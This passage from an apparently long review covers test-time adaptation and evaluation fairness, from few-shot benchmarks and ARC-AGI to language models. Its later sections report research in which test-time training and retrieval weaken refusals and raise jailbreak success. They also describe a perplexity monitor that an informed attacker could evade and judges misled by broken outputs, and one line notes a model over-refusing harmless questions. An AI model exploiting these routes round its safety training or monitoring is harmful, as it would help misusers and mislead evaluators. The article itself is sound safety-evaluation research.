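| SimpleShot (inductive) | about 80% | 80.1% |
| PT-MAP | 85.3% | 67.1% |
| TIM, with λ retuned | 83.9% | 79.8% |
| Entropy-min | 82.1% | 74.8% |
| LaplacianShot | 82.1% | 81.6% |
| BD-CSPN | 82.0% | 80.2% |

PT-MAP drops from first place to last. SimpleShot, a nearest-neighbor method, does about equally well under both conditions, so there is practically no input shift, and PT-MAP's loss of 18.2 points is almost entirely an adaptation gap. Much of that loss follows from having to use the five labels equally often, since even a classifier that recognized every image perfectly would average only about 76% on these tasks under that constraint.

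More than half of the transductive methods in the study did worse overall than the inductive baselines, even though their appeal was higher accuracy. Unlabeled images can still help, however. LaplacianShot lost almost no accuracy, and a version of TIM that Veilleux and colleagues modified to tolerate unequal classes reached 82.5%, above SimpleShot. With only one labeled image per class, all the transductive methods lost accuracy, but TIM still reached 67.3%, compared with 63.0% for SimpleShot.

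TIM's figures in the table depend on a retuned λ. With the original setting, it would have lost about 18 points across the benchmarks instead of 4. Retuning required labeled validation tasks with classes of unequal size, so the operator needs some idea of how unequal the real classes will be. The Dirichlet setting is also a guess about this, chosen to make single-class query sets very unlikely. That guess is reasonable for many uses, but not for a wildlife camera that photographs almost nothing but deer. As the imbalance grew, SimpleShot overtook most of the transductive methods.

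### Test images that normalize one another

An earlier version of the problem came from batch normalization. Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. MAML, an influential method from 2017, learns starting weights from which a few gradient steps on the support set produce a good classifier. It also normalizes the query images with statistics computed from those same images, and researchers copied this in other methods.

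In *TaskNorm*, Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested how much MAML's accuracy depended on which query images the network processed together. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, with five classes and five labeled examples of each, accuracy was 99.2% when the network processed all the query images at once, 23.2% when it processed them one class at a time, and 22.0% when it processed them singly. Guessing gives 20%, so the network did barely better than chance on single characters. On mini-ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 59.7%, 27.2% and 30.3%.

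Bronskill and colleagues considered comparisons with such methods unfair because a transductive method has more information when it makes a prediction. They argued that such methods must be labeled, since papers rarely mentioned that this kind of normalization was transductive. Veilleux and colleagues, who also criticized the benchmarks, pointed out that inductive and transductive methods receive the same training and test data. Both statements are correct, because the data for the whole task are the same, but for any single prediction the transductive method also has the other query images. Whether the comparison is unfair depends on whether a user would supply those other images.

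The leak was also avoidable. TaskNorm computes normalization statistics from the support images and combines them with statistics from the one image it is classifying, so the other query images have no effect. It scored 98.6% on Omniglot and 58.7% on mini-ImageNet, within about a point of the transductive version. The original results were therefore a fair guide to how well a network could learn from five examples, though they were very misleading about how those particular networks would perform on one photograph at a time.

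### Training on a puzzle's worked examples

ARC-AGI is a benchmark of grid puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test whether a system can work out rules it has not seen before. Each puzzle in the original version has two to seven labeled demonstrations, which pair a colored input grid with the correct output grid. The solver must then produce the exact outputs for one to three unlabeled inputs, with two attempts at each. A solver that trains on the demonstrations uses correct answers, which Tent and the other image methods never had during adaptation, but every solver receives these answers as part of the puzzle.

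Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, described how to do this with a language model. Take a puzzle with three demonstrations:

1. The program hides the output of one demonstration and treats the other two as the examples, which gives a practice puzzle with a known answer. Doing this for each demonstration gives three practice puzzles.
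2. It reorders the examples, flips and rotates the grids and swaps the colors to make up to 250 practice puzzles.
3. It trains a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, to predict the practice outputs. The model's original weights stay as they were.
4. The adapted model answers several flipped and rotated versions of the real query. The program reverses the transformations and submits the two most common answers.

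The next puzzle gets a fresh adapter. The procedure raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all 400 puzzles of the public evaluation set from 18.3% to 47.1%, although part of this gain comes from the voting in the last step. Akyürek and colleagues then combined their method with another team's model and a program-writing system. The combination scored 61.9% on the public set, close to the human average of 60.2%, but only 47.5% on a hidden set. They suggest that the hidden puzzles may differ more from the training material, and acknowledge that the public ones could have been in the base model's training data.

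Because each puzzle gets its own adapter, the solver is still a frozen system. Akyürek and colleagues also trained one adapter on all the test puzzles together. On 80 puzzles, it solved seven fewer than separate adapters did, probably because the puzzles look alike but follow conflicting rules.

The shared adapter had the opposite effect on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal tasks, each with ten labeled examples. Separate adapters raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%, and a shared one raised it further. Training on many of these tasks improves answers on others. For example, training on logic problems with five objects also improved the answers to problems with three. Akyürek and colleagues describe using the shared adapter as training on the entire dataset at once. A solver that uses it does depend on the rest of the test, and would not get the same benefit if it were given only the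 three-object problems.

### What the Hierarchical Reasoning Model was trained on

In June 2025, the Singapore-based laboratory Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which scored 41% on the same public puzzles with 27 million parameters, about 300 times fewer than the model Akyürek and colleagues used. Sapient attributed the result to a brain-inspired design, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for carrying out the work. In August, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, examined this explanation in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning, so the design explained little of the score.

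The training data explained much more. Sapient had trained HRM on the demonstrations from 960 puzzles: 400 from the benchmark's training set, 160 from a related benchmark, and 400 from the evaluation set itself. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on demonstrations from the evaluation puzzles, accuracy fell from 41% to 31%, so the model kept about three quarters of its score without the other 560 puzzles.

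ARC Prize doesn't consider this data leakage, because the outputs HRM had to predict were never in its training data. It describes HRM's approach as test-time training without pretraining. Other test puzzles still contributed to the 31% score, since HRM trained on all 400 sets of demonstrations together. ARC Prize did not test HRM on one puzzle at a time, but guessed that it would then score about the same as an earlier method that handles each puzzle separately and scores 21%. If so, about 10 points came from training on the other puzzles' demonstrations.

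HRM also receives no demonstrations when it answers. Its input is a grid and an identifier for the grid's puzzle. It can only use identifiers from its training, so it cannot attempt a new puzzle without further training. The 41% is the result of a procedure that includes training on each new set of puzzles.

That procedure does work on new puzzles. It scored 32% when ARC Prize ran it on 100 hidden puzzles, whereas a method that had only fitted the public set might have dropped to 10% or less. The run took more than nine hours and cost $1.48 per puzzle.

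### The current ARC Prize rules

Under the testing policy it applied in November 2026, ARC Prize aims to give no test-taker, human or AI, additional information or answers. It keeps the scoring puzzles private and checks whether a submitted system's public and hidden scores agree to within 10 points on the original benchmark and 3 points on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. A large difference suggests that the developers fitted their system to the public puzzles. The check isn't designed to catch adaptation during the hidden run, which can raise both scores equally.

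ARC Prize's general rules for its 2026 competition require open-source code and prohibit internet access during evaluation. Neither the rules nor the testing policy mentions test-time training, but the organizers clearly accept it. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's competition, describes entrants who fine-tuned on each private puzzle and predicts that language models will mainly handle unfamiliar tasks this way. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the top three entries of 2025 also used test-time training.

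*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that winning scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. Weight updates are no longer the only way that leading entries learn during the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents for ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games without instructions. These agents record confirmed rules and failed hypotheses in files. They learn from the context and these files, and their weights don't change in response to the test games.

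Even when a benchmark permits adaptation, not every pair of scores is comparable. On the first two versions of the benchmark, the foundation tests commercial models as direct predictors, without tools. Training a network for hours on the test puzzles' demonstrations measures something else. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reaches 44% on the original benchmark by training a small transformer from scratch at test time, and sensibly compares the result only with models that train in a similar way.

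### When using the test inputs is fair

The argument for allowing adaptation is that an evaluation should measure the system people will use. If an office worker shows an assistant three completed forms and asks for a fourth, the assistant has labeled demonstrations it can learn from. A test that forbade this learning would measure an assistant that nobody intends to deploy. The argument is especially strong for ARC-AGI, which is designed to measure how well systems learn new rules.

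The argument against adapting to test inputs is that a test set can supply more information than the eventual user does. Equal class sizes are the clearest example, since no user can guarantee them without knowing the answers. Whether a user has a batch of unlabeled images depends on the application. A hospital may well have a whole day's scans to process, but someone identifying a mushroom has one photograph. Bronskill and colleagues add that pooling inputs can violate privacy, which may rule it out even when there are enough inputs.

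The same score can therefore be a fair measure of a method in one product and not in another. Training HRM on a puzzle's own demonstrations is fair wherever users provide demonstrations and can wait for the training, but training it on the demonstrations of 399 other puzzles is fair only if users bring puzzles in large sets. Nobody cheated to obtain the 41%, but a buyer with one puzzle can't tell from that number alone what to expect.

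### Dangerous-capability tests

In a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the relevant user is the most capable person likely to misuse the model. The test can understate the danger if it leaves out ways of adapting the model that this person will have. In the extreme case of HRM, an institute that tested only the weights on new puzzles would find no ability, while a user with the training code would solve about a third of them. Anyone who can download a language model's weights can likewise train the model on worked examples of a harmful task.

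Smaller differences in setup also matter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model kept its earlier reasoning and the software condensed long histories instead of losing them. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for managing context, according to EconoTimes (2026). These are harmless games, and the difference could be larger or smaller on a test of hacking. But a release rule with an 80% threshold would have led to different decisions in the two setups.

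An evaluation can also overstate the danger by asking many related questions in one stream. Suppose an agent with a memory answers 100 questions about the same family of software flaws, and its success rate climbs steadily from 20% on the first to 60% on the last. The evaluators report the average, 40%. But for someone who asks only one question, the agent would succeed 20% of the time, half the reported rate. Methods that apply reinforcement learning to the test questions could produce a similar rise even in an agent without a memory.

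The 60% still matters, however, because a person seriously trying to build a weapon or break into a network will probably ask a long series of related questions, much like the test. For that user, the later answers are the realistic ones, and even the 40% is too low by the end of the series. Resetting the agent after each question would remove the influence of the test's construction, but also the learning that makes a determined attacker's agent more dangerous.

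## Language models that train on the prompts they receive

A language model can also adjust its weights to unlabeled inputs. Akyürek and colleagues' puzzle solver trained on demonstrations with known outputs, but most prompts include no such demonstrations, so the model needs another training signal. It can use agreement among its own answers, or it can learn to predict the prompt's text, much as the network in Sun and colleagues' original test-time training learned to predict an image's rotation. Both methods change the weights that produce the model's refusals, so they can change how often it refuses.

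### Rewarding the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, proposed test-time reinforcement learning for questions with a short final result, such as math problems:

1. The model writes 64 answers to the same question. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and takes the most common result as the label.
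3. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. A gradient step makes the rewarded answers more likely. To save computing time, this step uses only 32 of the 64 answers.

If ŷᵢ is the result of answer i and y* is the most common result, the reward is

R(ŷᵢ) = 1 if ŷᵢ = y*, and 0 otherwise,

and the weights θ change by

θ ← θ + η ∇E[R],

where η is the step size and E[R] is the expected reward. The correct answer doesn't appear in either formula. The model goes through the whole set of questions repeatedly, 10 times for a benchmark of 500 problems and 80 times for a much smaller one.

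The gains in math were large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the competition problems of AIME 2024, from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC, an easier competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, gained less, rising from 23.3% to 32.3% on AMC.

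Zuo and colleagues scored the models on the same questions they had trained on, so these are transductive results. On MATH-500, the learning curve came close to that of a model trained with the correct answers. Training on one benchmark also improved scores on the others. The model did more than learn to reproduce its original votes, because its labels improved as it did. In one run on AMC, the average accuracy of single answers ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of the original model's majority vote.

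### When the majority is wrong

On AIME 2024, the majority answer was at first correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were the same as they would have been with the correct labels. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". They explain that the model's wrong answers vary, so most of them don't match an incorrect majority answer and are still correctly marked wrong.

Suppose the correct result is 12, and of 64 answers, 10 give 15, 4 give 12, and the other 50 give assorted wrong numbers. The most common answer, 15, becomes the label. The 50 scattered answers correctly get 0, so 78% of the rewards are right. But the 10 answers that are rewarded are all wrong, and the 4 correct ones get nothing. The update makes 15 more likely, so any benefit has to come from other questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer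 can gain a larger share of the vote in each round, and proposes checking answers with an external tool.

Sampling more answers doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of error. The sample may be too small to show which result the model favors, or the model may favor a wrong result. For a question with two possible results, let ρ be the probability that a single answer is correct and m the number of answers. The probability that the vote misses the result the model favors is at most

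exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²),

which shrinks quickly as m grows. If ρ is 0.6, the majority of 5 answers is wrong 32% of the time, and the majority of 65 is wrong about 5% of the time. If ρ is 0.4, the same increase in votes raises the error from 68% to about 95%. Without outside information, nobody can tell the two cases apart, since the answers split 60 to 40 in both.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a label only when agreement is strong. This filters out labels that win a close vote, but a wrong answer still passes if agreement on it is strong. Zuo and colleagues also found that their method depends on what the model already knows. Training a smaller Qwen model raised its accuracy by 45.4 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and by 16.8 points on the hardest.

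A harmful request has no correct numerical answer that a majority vote could identify. If a model refuses a request in 70% of its answers and the program counts the refusals as the same result, training on the majority vote should push the model toward always refusing. The same training could push a model that complies in 70% of its answers toward always complying. The effect on safety should therefore depend on which prompts the model receives and how it already responds to them.

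### Math questions mixed with harmful prompts

*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model trained for 250 steps on the 83 AMC problems, with eight prompts per step and 64 votes per prompt.

Khattar and colleagues measured ASR before and after training, using three collections of jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past safety training. The collections were JailbreakV-28k, WildJailbreak and Llama Artifacts. The last was designed to work against Llama 3 8B, one of the five models. They used another language model, LlamaGuard, to judge whether the responses were harmful.

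Training on math alone changed ASR by no more than 6 percentage points in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and jailbreak set. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B, whose ASR on WildJailbreak dropped from 35% to 5%. Khattar and colleagues note this case but don't explain it.

They then mixed in about 50 harmful prompts, equal to 60% of the number of math problems. After this training, ASR on held-out prompts from the same collection fell in 13 of the 15 combinations. It stayed at 1% in one and rose from 82% to 94% in the other, where Qwen2.5 1.5B trained on prompts from Llama Artifacts.

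Khattar and colleagues conclude that training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. That fits the rise to 94%, but it doesn't obviously fit Qwen2.5 0.5B, which complied with 74% of the Llama Artifacts prompts before training and none afterwards. Their explanation is that the program takes the last token of an answer (a word or part of a word) as its result. Refusals tend to end with the same token, while harmful answers end with many different ones. If 47 of 64 answers comply and each ends differently, while the other 17 refuse and end with the same token, the "majority" result is the refusal. Whether training increases or reduces compliance can therefore depend on how the program extracts a result from each answer.

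The models also learned less math from the mixture than from math alone, in all 15 combinations. Qwen2.5 1.5B went from 24.0% to 37.7% on AMC when it trained on math alone, but reached only 32.3% to 36.0% with harmful prompts mixed in. The three Llama models ended below their starting accuracy in eight of nine mixed runs, and Llama 3 8B fell from 6.5% to zero in one of them. Khattar and colleagues extended the mixed runs to 350 steps to compensate for the additional prompts. By the proportions they give, the models still got about an eighth less math training, but that would not push accuracy below where it started.

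The models may have failed because they began to reuse stock phrases during training. In the training logs, Llama 3.2 1B often called a problem a classic and gave the answer as 0. This resembles the collapse of an image classifier that assigns one class to every picture. A model that can no longer solve a math problem may also be unable to write a useful answer to a harmful request, so a low ASR could mean either that the model has learned to refuse or that it has stopped working. Testing how each model answers harmless requests would help to distinguish the two.

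Small changes in ASR also deserve some caution. The same untrained Llama 3.2 1B had an ASR on WildJailbreak of 20% in the math-only experiment and 6% in the mixed one. On Llama Artifacts, its starting values were 0% and 18%, respectively. The starting values for JailbreakV-28k agree to within 1 point, so comparisons on that set are the most reliable.

### Harmless prompts push the other way

Khattar and colleagues repeated the experiment, replacing the harmful prompts with 50 harmless ones from UltraFeedback, a collection of ordinary instructions. ASR on JailbreakV-28k rose in all five models. The table compares the results with those of the other two kinds of training.

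| Model | Before training | After math only | After math and harmful prompts | After math and harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% | 24% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% | 7% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–5% | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

The increases of 2 and 3 points could be noise, but those of 11, 13 and 16 points are much larger than the variation in the starting values. The harmless instructions also reduced the math gains by 0.4 to 14.6 points.

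Khattar and colleagues think that rewarding the models for following instructions made them more willing to follow any instruction, including harmful ones. This agrees with earlier research on ordinary fine-tuning (further training by a developer before release). *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that fine-tuning on widely used harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training. One proposed reason is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so small changes to the weights can undo it.

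The experiment doesn't establish which explanation is right. Answers to an open-ended instruction rarely end with the same word, so the vote may have rewarded a few answers almost at random. In that case, the models may have lost some of their safety training without learning anything about instructions. Changing the weights probably isn't enough by itself to change ASR, though, since 250 steps of math-only training left it about the same. The comparison isn't exact, because the runs with harmless instructions lasted 350 steps.

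Comparing Khattar and colleagues' two mixtures suggests a problem for evaluators, although the paper doesn't treat them as a test and a deployment. A test suite full of harmful prompts can train such a system to refuse, while ordinary use trains it to comply. Averaged over the five models, ASR on JailbreakV-28k was about 13% before adaptation, 3.8% after the mixture with harmful prompts, and 21.6% after the one with harmless instructions. If the first mixture were the evaluation and the second the deployment, the adaptation gap would be about 18 points. Testing the original weights with updates switched off would also underestimate the deployment rate, by about 9 points.

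This inference goes well beyond what the experiment measured. The models were small and trained on each prompt about 20 times, whereas most prompts reach a deployed assistant once. The experiment tested the harmless mixture against only one jailbreak set. Training on harmful test prompts also doesn't always increase refusal, as the rise from 82% to 94% shows. In such a case, the evaluation would make the system look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use.

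An operator can limit the problem by restricting which prompts produce updates. Khattar and colleagues tried a filter that allows a reward only when the majority answer is a number. With Qwen2.5 0.5B and harmful prompts from JailbreakV-28k, both the drop in attack success rate and the loss of math accuracy disappeared. The filter suits a math tutor, whose useful answers are numbers, but a general assistant has no similarly simple way to tell which prompts are safe to learn from.

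### Training on one prompt, then resetting

In some methods, the model trains on a prompt, answers it, and returns to its original weights, so changes do not accumulate from one prompt to the next. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, examined whether even this brief training affects refusals.

In their simplest experiment, the model learns to predict the user's prompt. For a prompt with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss is

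L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), summed over the prompt's tokens.

The model takes 1, 2, 5 or 10 gradient steps to lower this loss, then answers the same prompt with the adjusted weights. Earlier work had found that training on the prompt can improve a model's answers. This training needs no votes, examples or correct answer.

Because of the reset, the system counts as frozen and its adaptation gap is zero, as with the standard version of Sun and colleagues' method. The evaluator still has to leave the training step on, because the released weights without that step are a different system.

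Antonelli and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 50 harmful requests. Each model answered every request ten times. Their main measure, ASR@10, is the share of requests for which at least one of the ten answers is harmful. Training a LoRA adapter on the unmodified request raised the average ASR@10 from 4% to 17%. The average share of individual answers that were harmful rose from about 1% to 8%. The models saw only the requests during this training, with no harmful answers.

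Individual models differed widely from the average. Qwen2.5 7B went from 1 of 50 requests to 19, and Llama 3 8B from 1 to 11. Gemma 7B never exceeded its original 10%. The two largest models barely changed. Qwen3 32B stayed at 2% or below, and Llama 3 70B rose from 4% to at most 8%, a difference of two requests. These two used training settings adapted from smaller models, so tuning them further might have produced a larger effect.

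The 17% figure also uses whichever of the four step counts was most harmful for each model. Picking the highest of four noisy measurements raises the average even if training has no effect. With 50 requests and a true rate of 4%, this could account for at most about 3 points of the 13-point rise. But a provider would normally choose the number of steps before knowing which is worst for safety. Averaging the seven models at each step count gives lower figures, shown below with results for JailbreakBench, which covers many kinds of misuse, and for a set of requests about illegal drugs, explosives and weapons of mass destruction.

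| Gradient steps | Main set (50 requests) | JailbreakBench (100) | Drugs and weapons (48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 4.7% | 30.4% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 19.6% | 46.4% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 14.7% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 9.7% | 29.5% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 8.6% | 26.2% |
| Worst step count for each model | 17.1% | 23.3% | 52.1% |

One training step on the prompt raised the average on all three sets, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. More steps weakened the effect, and on the last set they reversed it. In an extreme example, Qwen3 8B's ASR@10 on the drugs and weapons set was 19% without training, 85% after one step and 0% after five. An evaluation with five steps would therefore give a badly wrong result for a product that takes one. On the same set, Qwen3 32B rose from 10% to 25%, which weakens the conclusion that large models are resistant.

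Antonelli and colleagues did not see the effect when they ran the training through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service. Neither Qwen3 8B nor GPT-OSS 120B gave any harmful answers after five or ten steps on the unmodified requests. For Qwen3 8B, this is close to the local result of 2% at both step counts. The researchers reused their local settings without adjusting them for Tinker, so other settings might give a different result.

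Antonelli et al. and Khattar et al. also tested deliberate attacks, which raised the attack success rate much more than ordinary prompts did, in some cases to 100%.

Antonelli and colleagues conclude on their project page that safety evaluation has to "go dynamic" because static testing misses weaknesses that appear only when the weights change. Tests of the original weights do miss these weaknesses. But when a product trains on a single unmodified prompt, an ordinary benchmark is enough if it runs the complete product with the same number of training steps as in deployment. Evaluation is harder when a product keeps its updates, or when it lets users supply training material, since the evaluator then has to consider what they might supply.

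### Broken answers that look harmful

Training on a small amount of text can damage a model. The model may then repeat one phrase until it reaches the output limit, copy the request, or offer to help and then write nothing useful. These outputs contain no harmful information, but many begin with an agreeable phrase, so an automated judge can misclassify them as compliant.

Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 such broken outputs from their experiments. Their judge, Llama 3 70B, marked all 50 as harmful. The judge was right on 91% of 300 ordinary responses that people had already labeled, but its accuracy fell to 78% when they added the 50 broken outputs.

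Antonelli and colleagues tried several ways to correct this. Simple rules that look for things such as repetition and copied text caught 45 of the 50. The other five looked like well-organized instructions but had blanks where the content should have been. A second language model, asked only whether a response was a real answer, caught all 50. It also rejected some real answers that the benchmark had cut off, so they told it to ignore such cuts. With this change, the combined accuracy was 92.3%.

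The judge's accuracy dropped by 13 points on a collection in which one response in seven was broken. The paper's introduction describes this as an overestimate of ASR by up to 13 points, but the error in a measured ASR depends on how many broken outputs the model produces, and could be smaller or larger.

The ASR figures above include the correction, which counts broken outputs as safe. This is reasonable for a measure of harmful answers, but it gives a badly damaged model a very good score. Damage could be one reason ASR fell again after five or ten steps, and an evaluator could check this by reporting the share of broken outputs separately. The same check would help interpret the low ASR of Khattar and colleagues' models after training on harmful prompts.

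### A check on the updated weights

A provider can also examine the weights after each update. Antonelli and colleagues propose doing this with *perplexity*, the exponential of a model's average loss per token on a text. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions with the beginnings of compliant answers. For each question i, it calculates

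Dᵢ = (perplexity before the update) − (perplexity after it).

It then divides the average of these differences by their standard deviation and flags the update if the result exceeds a threshold. A high result means that compliant answers have become more predictable across the set. The check needs only the old and new weights, not the user's data.

On four models, with thresholds chosen on half of the data, the check flagged every attack in the other half and no more than 2% of harmless requests. An attacker who learned or guessed the private questions could probably evade it, as Antonelli and colleagues acknowledge. The test also didn't include updates on unmodified harmful requests, the updates that raised the average from 4% to 17%.

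Measuring perplexity can't replace testing what the model writes. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Perplexity* by giving three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, sentences containing made-up access codes. After one gradient step on a sentence, they removed the sentence and asked the model for the code.

None of the models produced a correct code in 48 attempts at each kind of question (direct, reworded or delayed), although the loss on the correct answers fell by about 0.5 to 0.7. A fall of 0.5 in the loss on a token makes it about 1.65 times as likely. If its probability rises from 1% to 1.65%, the model will still almost always write something else.

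A stronger update did teach the smallest model the codes, and it answered 73% of direct questions and 54% of reworded ones correctly. But its score for *locality*, Song and colleagues' term for whether unrelated answers stay intact, fell from 97.9% to 9.7%. Although their test didn't cover refusals, it shows that teaching a model one small fact can change much else. An evaluator who checked only whether the model knew the code would miss nearly all of the damage.

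Song and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on test-time training and related kinds of memory. Many measured only loss, accuracy on long texts, or reward. These are fair measures of how well a model adapts to its current text, but weak evidence that an assistant will remember what a user told it. Song and colleagues recommend measuring later behavior directly and comparing a model that resets after each item with one that keeps its updates. This comparison shows how much of a change in behavior came from a single item and how much accumulated over the stream, which is useful for studying refusals as well as memory for facts.

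### Training toward vetted text

Developers can also use test-time training to try to make a model safer. *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (Shen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAP-TTA, a method intended to reduce social bias in stories. The model writes a story in segments of 128 tokens. After each segment, three classifiers score the text for toxicity. If the average score exceeds a threshold, the model takes ten gradient steps on a few passages from a vetted collection, then continues the story. The updates change only a LoRA adapter, which is reset to its starting values before the next story.

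In this method, the user's prompt can influence when the model trains and which kind of vetted passage it trains on, such as passages about race, gender or religion, but it never supplies the training text. This is an important difference from voting, which trains the model on its own answers. A stream of hateful prompts will trigger more updates, but each update uses text that the operator has approved. To keep updates stable, the method scales each parameter's step using a measure of the parameter's sensitivity, which Shen and colleagues calculate before release. An update took about 0.8 seconds, compared with more than 5 seconds for two standard methods.

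The measured benefit was small. On 300 prompts selected for toxicity, the average bias score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.452 to 0.443, or to 0.437 with settings that triggered updates more often. Each average has a standard error of about 0.011 because scores vary widely between prompts, so differences this small could be due to chance. Comparing the models' scores prompt by prompt would reduce that uncertainty. The two standard methods, which also trained on vetted text, scored slightly higher than the unadapted model, at 0.460 and 0.468. In a separate test with human raters, a majority found bias in 3 of 20 stories from the original model and 2 of 20 from the adapted one.

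Even so, CAP-TTA shows that adaptation doesn't have to follow whatever users send. Its adapter resets between stories, so an evaluator has to reproduce the length of each story but not the order of users. The first segment always comes from the original weights, so a test that stops there would measure none of the adaptation. With eight segments instead of four, the average bias score was 0.420, although the text became somewhat less predictable to the language model that graded its quality.

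## Language models that answer from retrieved documents and web search

CAP-TTA trained its model on passages the operator had approved. Many deployed assistants instead retrieve outside text and add it to the model's context before answering, a simpler method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) that leaves the weights unchanged. RAG gives a model access to facts newer than its training data and reduces invented answers, so companies use it to connect models to internal documents, and search assistants use it to answer from the web.

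### From question to documents to answer

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, set out the standard procedure, which has four steps:

1. The user's question becomes a query q. Some systems search with the question itself, while others have the model write a search phrase.
2. A retriever scores the documents in a collection C by their similarity to q. A classic method, BM25, favors documents that share words with the query, especially rare ones. Other retrievers turn the query and each document into a list of numbers and compare the lists.
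3. The k documents with the highest scores form the set D.
4. The model G receives an instruction i, the documents and the question, and writes the answer r.

In short, r = G(i, D, q), where D is the top k documents in C for the query q.

Changing C can therefore change the answer even when the weights, the instruction and the question stay the same. Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant about mixing cleaning products, and the five best matches are all safety sheets. The next day, someone adds a chemistry handbook to the collection, and one of its chapters ranks third. The fifth-ranked sheet drops out, and the same question gets a different answer. A test run the day before measured the model together with the old collection.

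Whether retrieval counts as adaptation depends on what changes the document collection. If the collection is fixed, the answer depends only on the current question, so the system is frozen. The test still has to include retrieval from the right documents. If the operator adds documents, each update creates a new release state, and older test results may no longer apply. If users' inputs enter the collection, for example as support tickets or uploaded files, the system adapts.

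Web searches are one of the many things that change the open web. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an Anthropic finding that some commercial websites turn search queries into permanent pages. When Anthropic ran the same test repeatedly, its agents' queries left traces that later runs could find.

### Harmful questions with and without retrieval

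An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. According to an automated judge, most of the models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. For example, Llama 3 8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

Two automated judges agreed that the retrieved paragraphs contained harmful material for only 5.3% of the questions. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

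| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

About 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers came when the retrieved documents were labeled harmless. Some of those documents may have been harmful, since a paragraph was labeled harmful only if both judges agreed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers barely changed with retrieval. Gemma's low rates of unsafe answers are less reassuring, because with retrieval it also refused 22% of a set of harmless questions.

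Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, compared five small models with agents built on them that could search either Wikipedia or the web. On harmful prompts from the XSTest safety benchmark, the average refusal rate was 97% without retrieval, 80% with Wikipedia, and 78% or 83% with web search, depending on the agent software. On the SafeArena benchmark, it fell from 84% without retrieval to 63% with Wikipedia and about 60% with web search. Yu and colleagues conclude that safety declines as access broadens, but nearly all of the decline in these averages occurs between no retrieval and Wikipedia.

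Retrieving even one document lowered refusal rates, and better search results did not restore them. Instructions to consider ethics before searching and answering helped only partly. With these instructions, the Wikipedia agents refused 85% of the XSTest prompts and 72% of the SafeArena prompts.

### Why harmless documents can matter

Neither 2025 study fully isolates the effect of the documents, because adding retrieval also meant instructing the model to search or to answer from the documents provided. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to this kind of task. In the answers they examined, models sometimes reused harmless material for a harmful purpose, such as turning an article on countering climate-change denial into a speech promoting it. Models also added harmful details from their own training, even when told to use only the documents.

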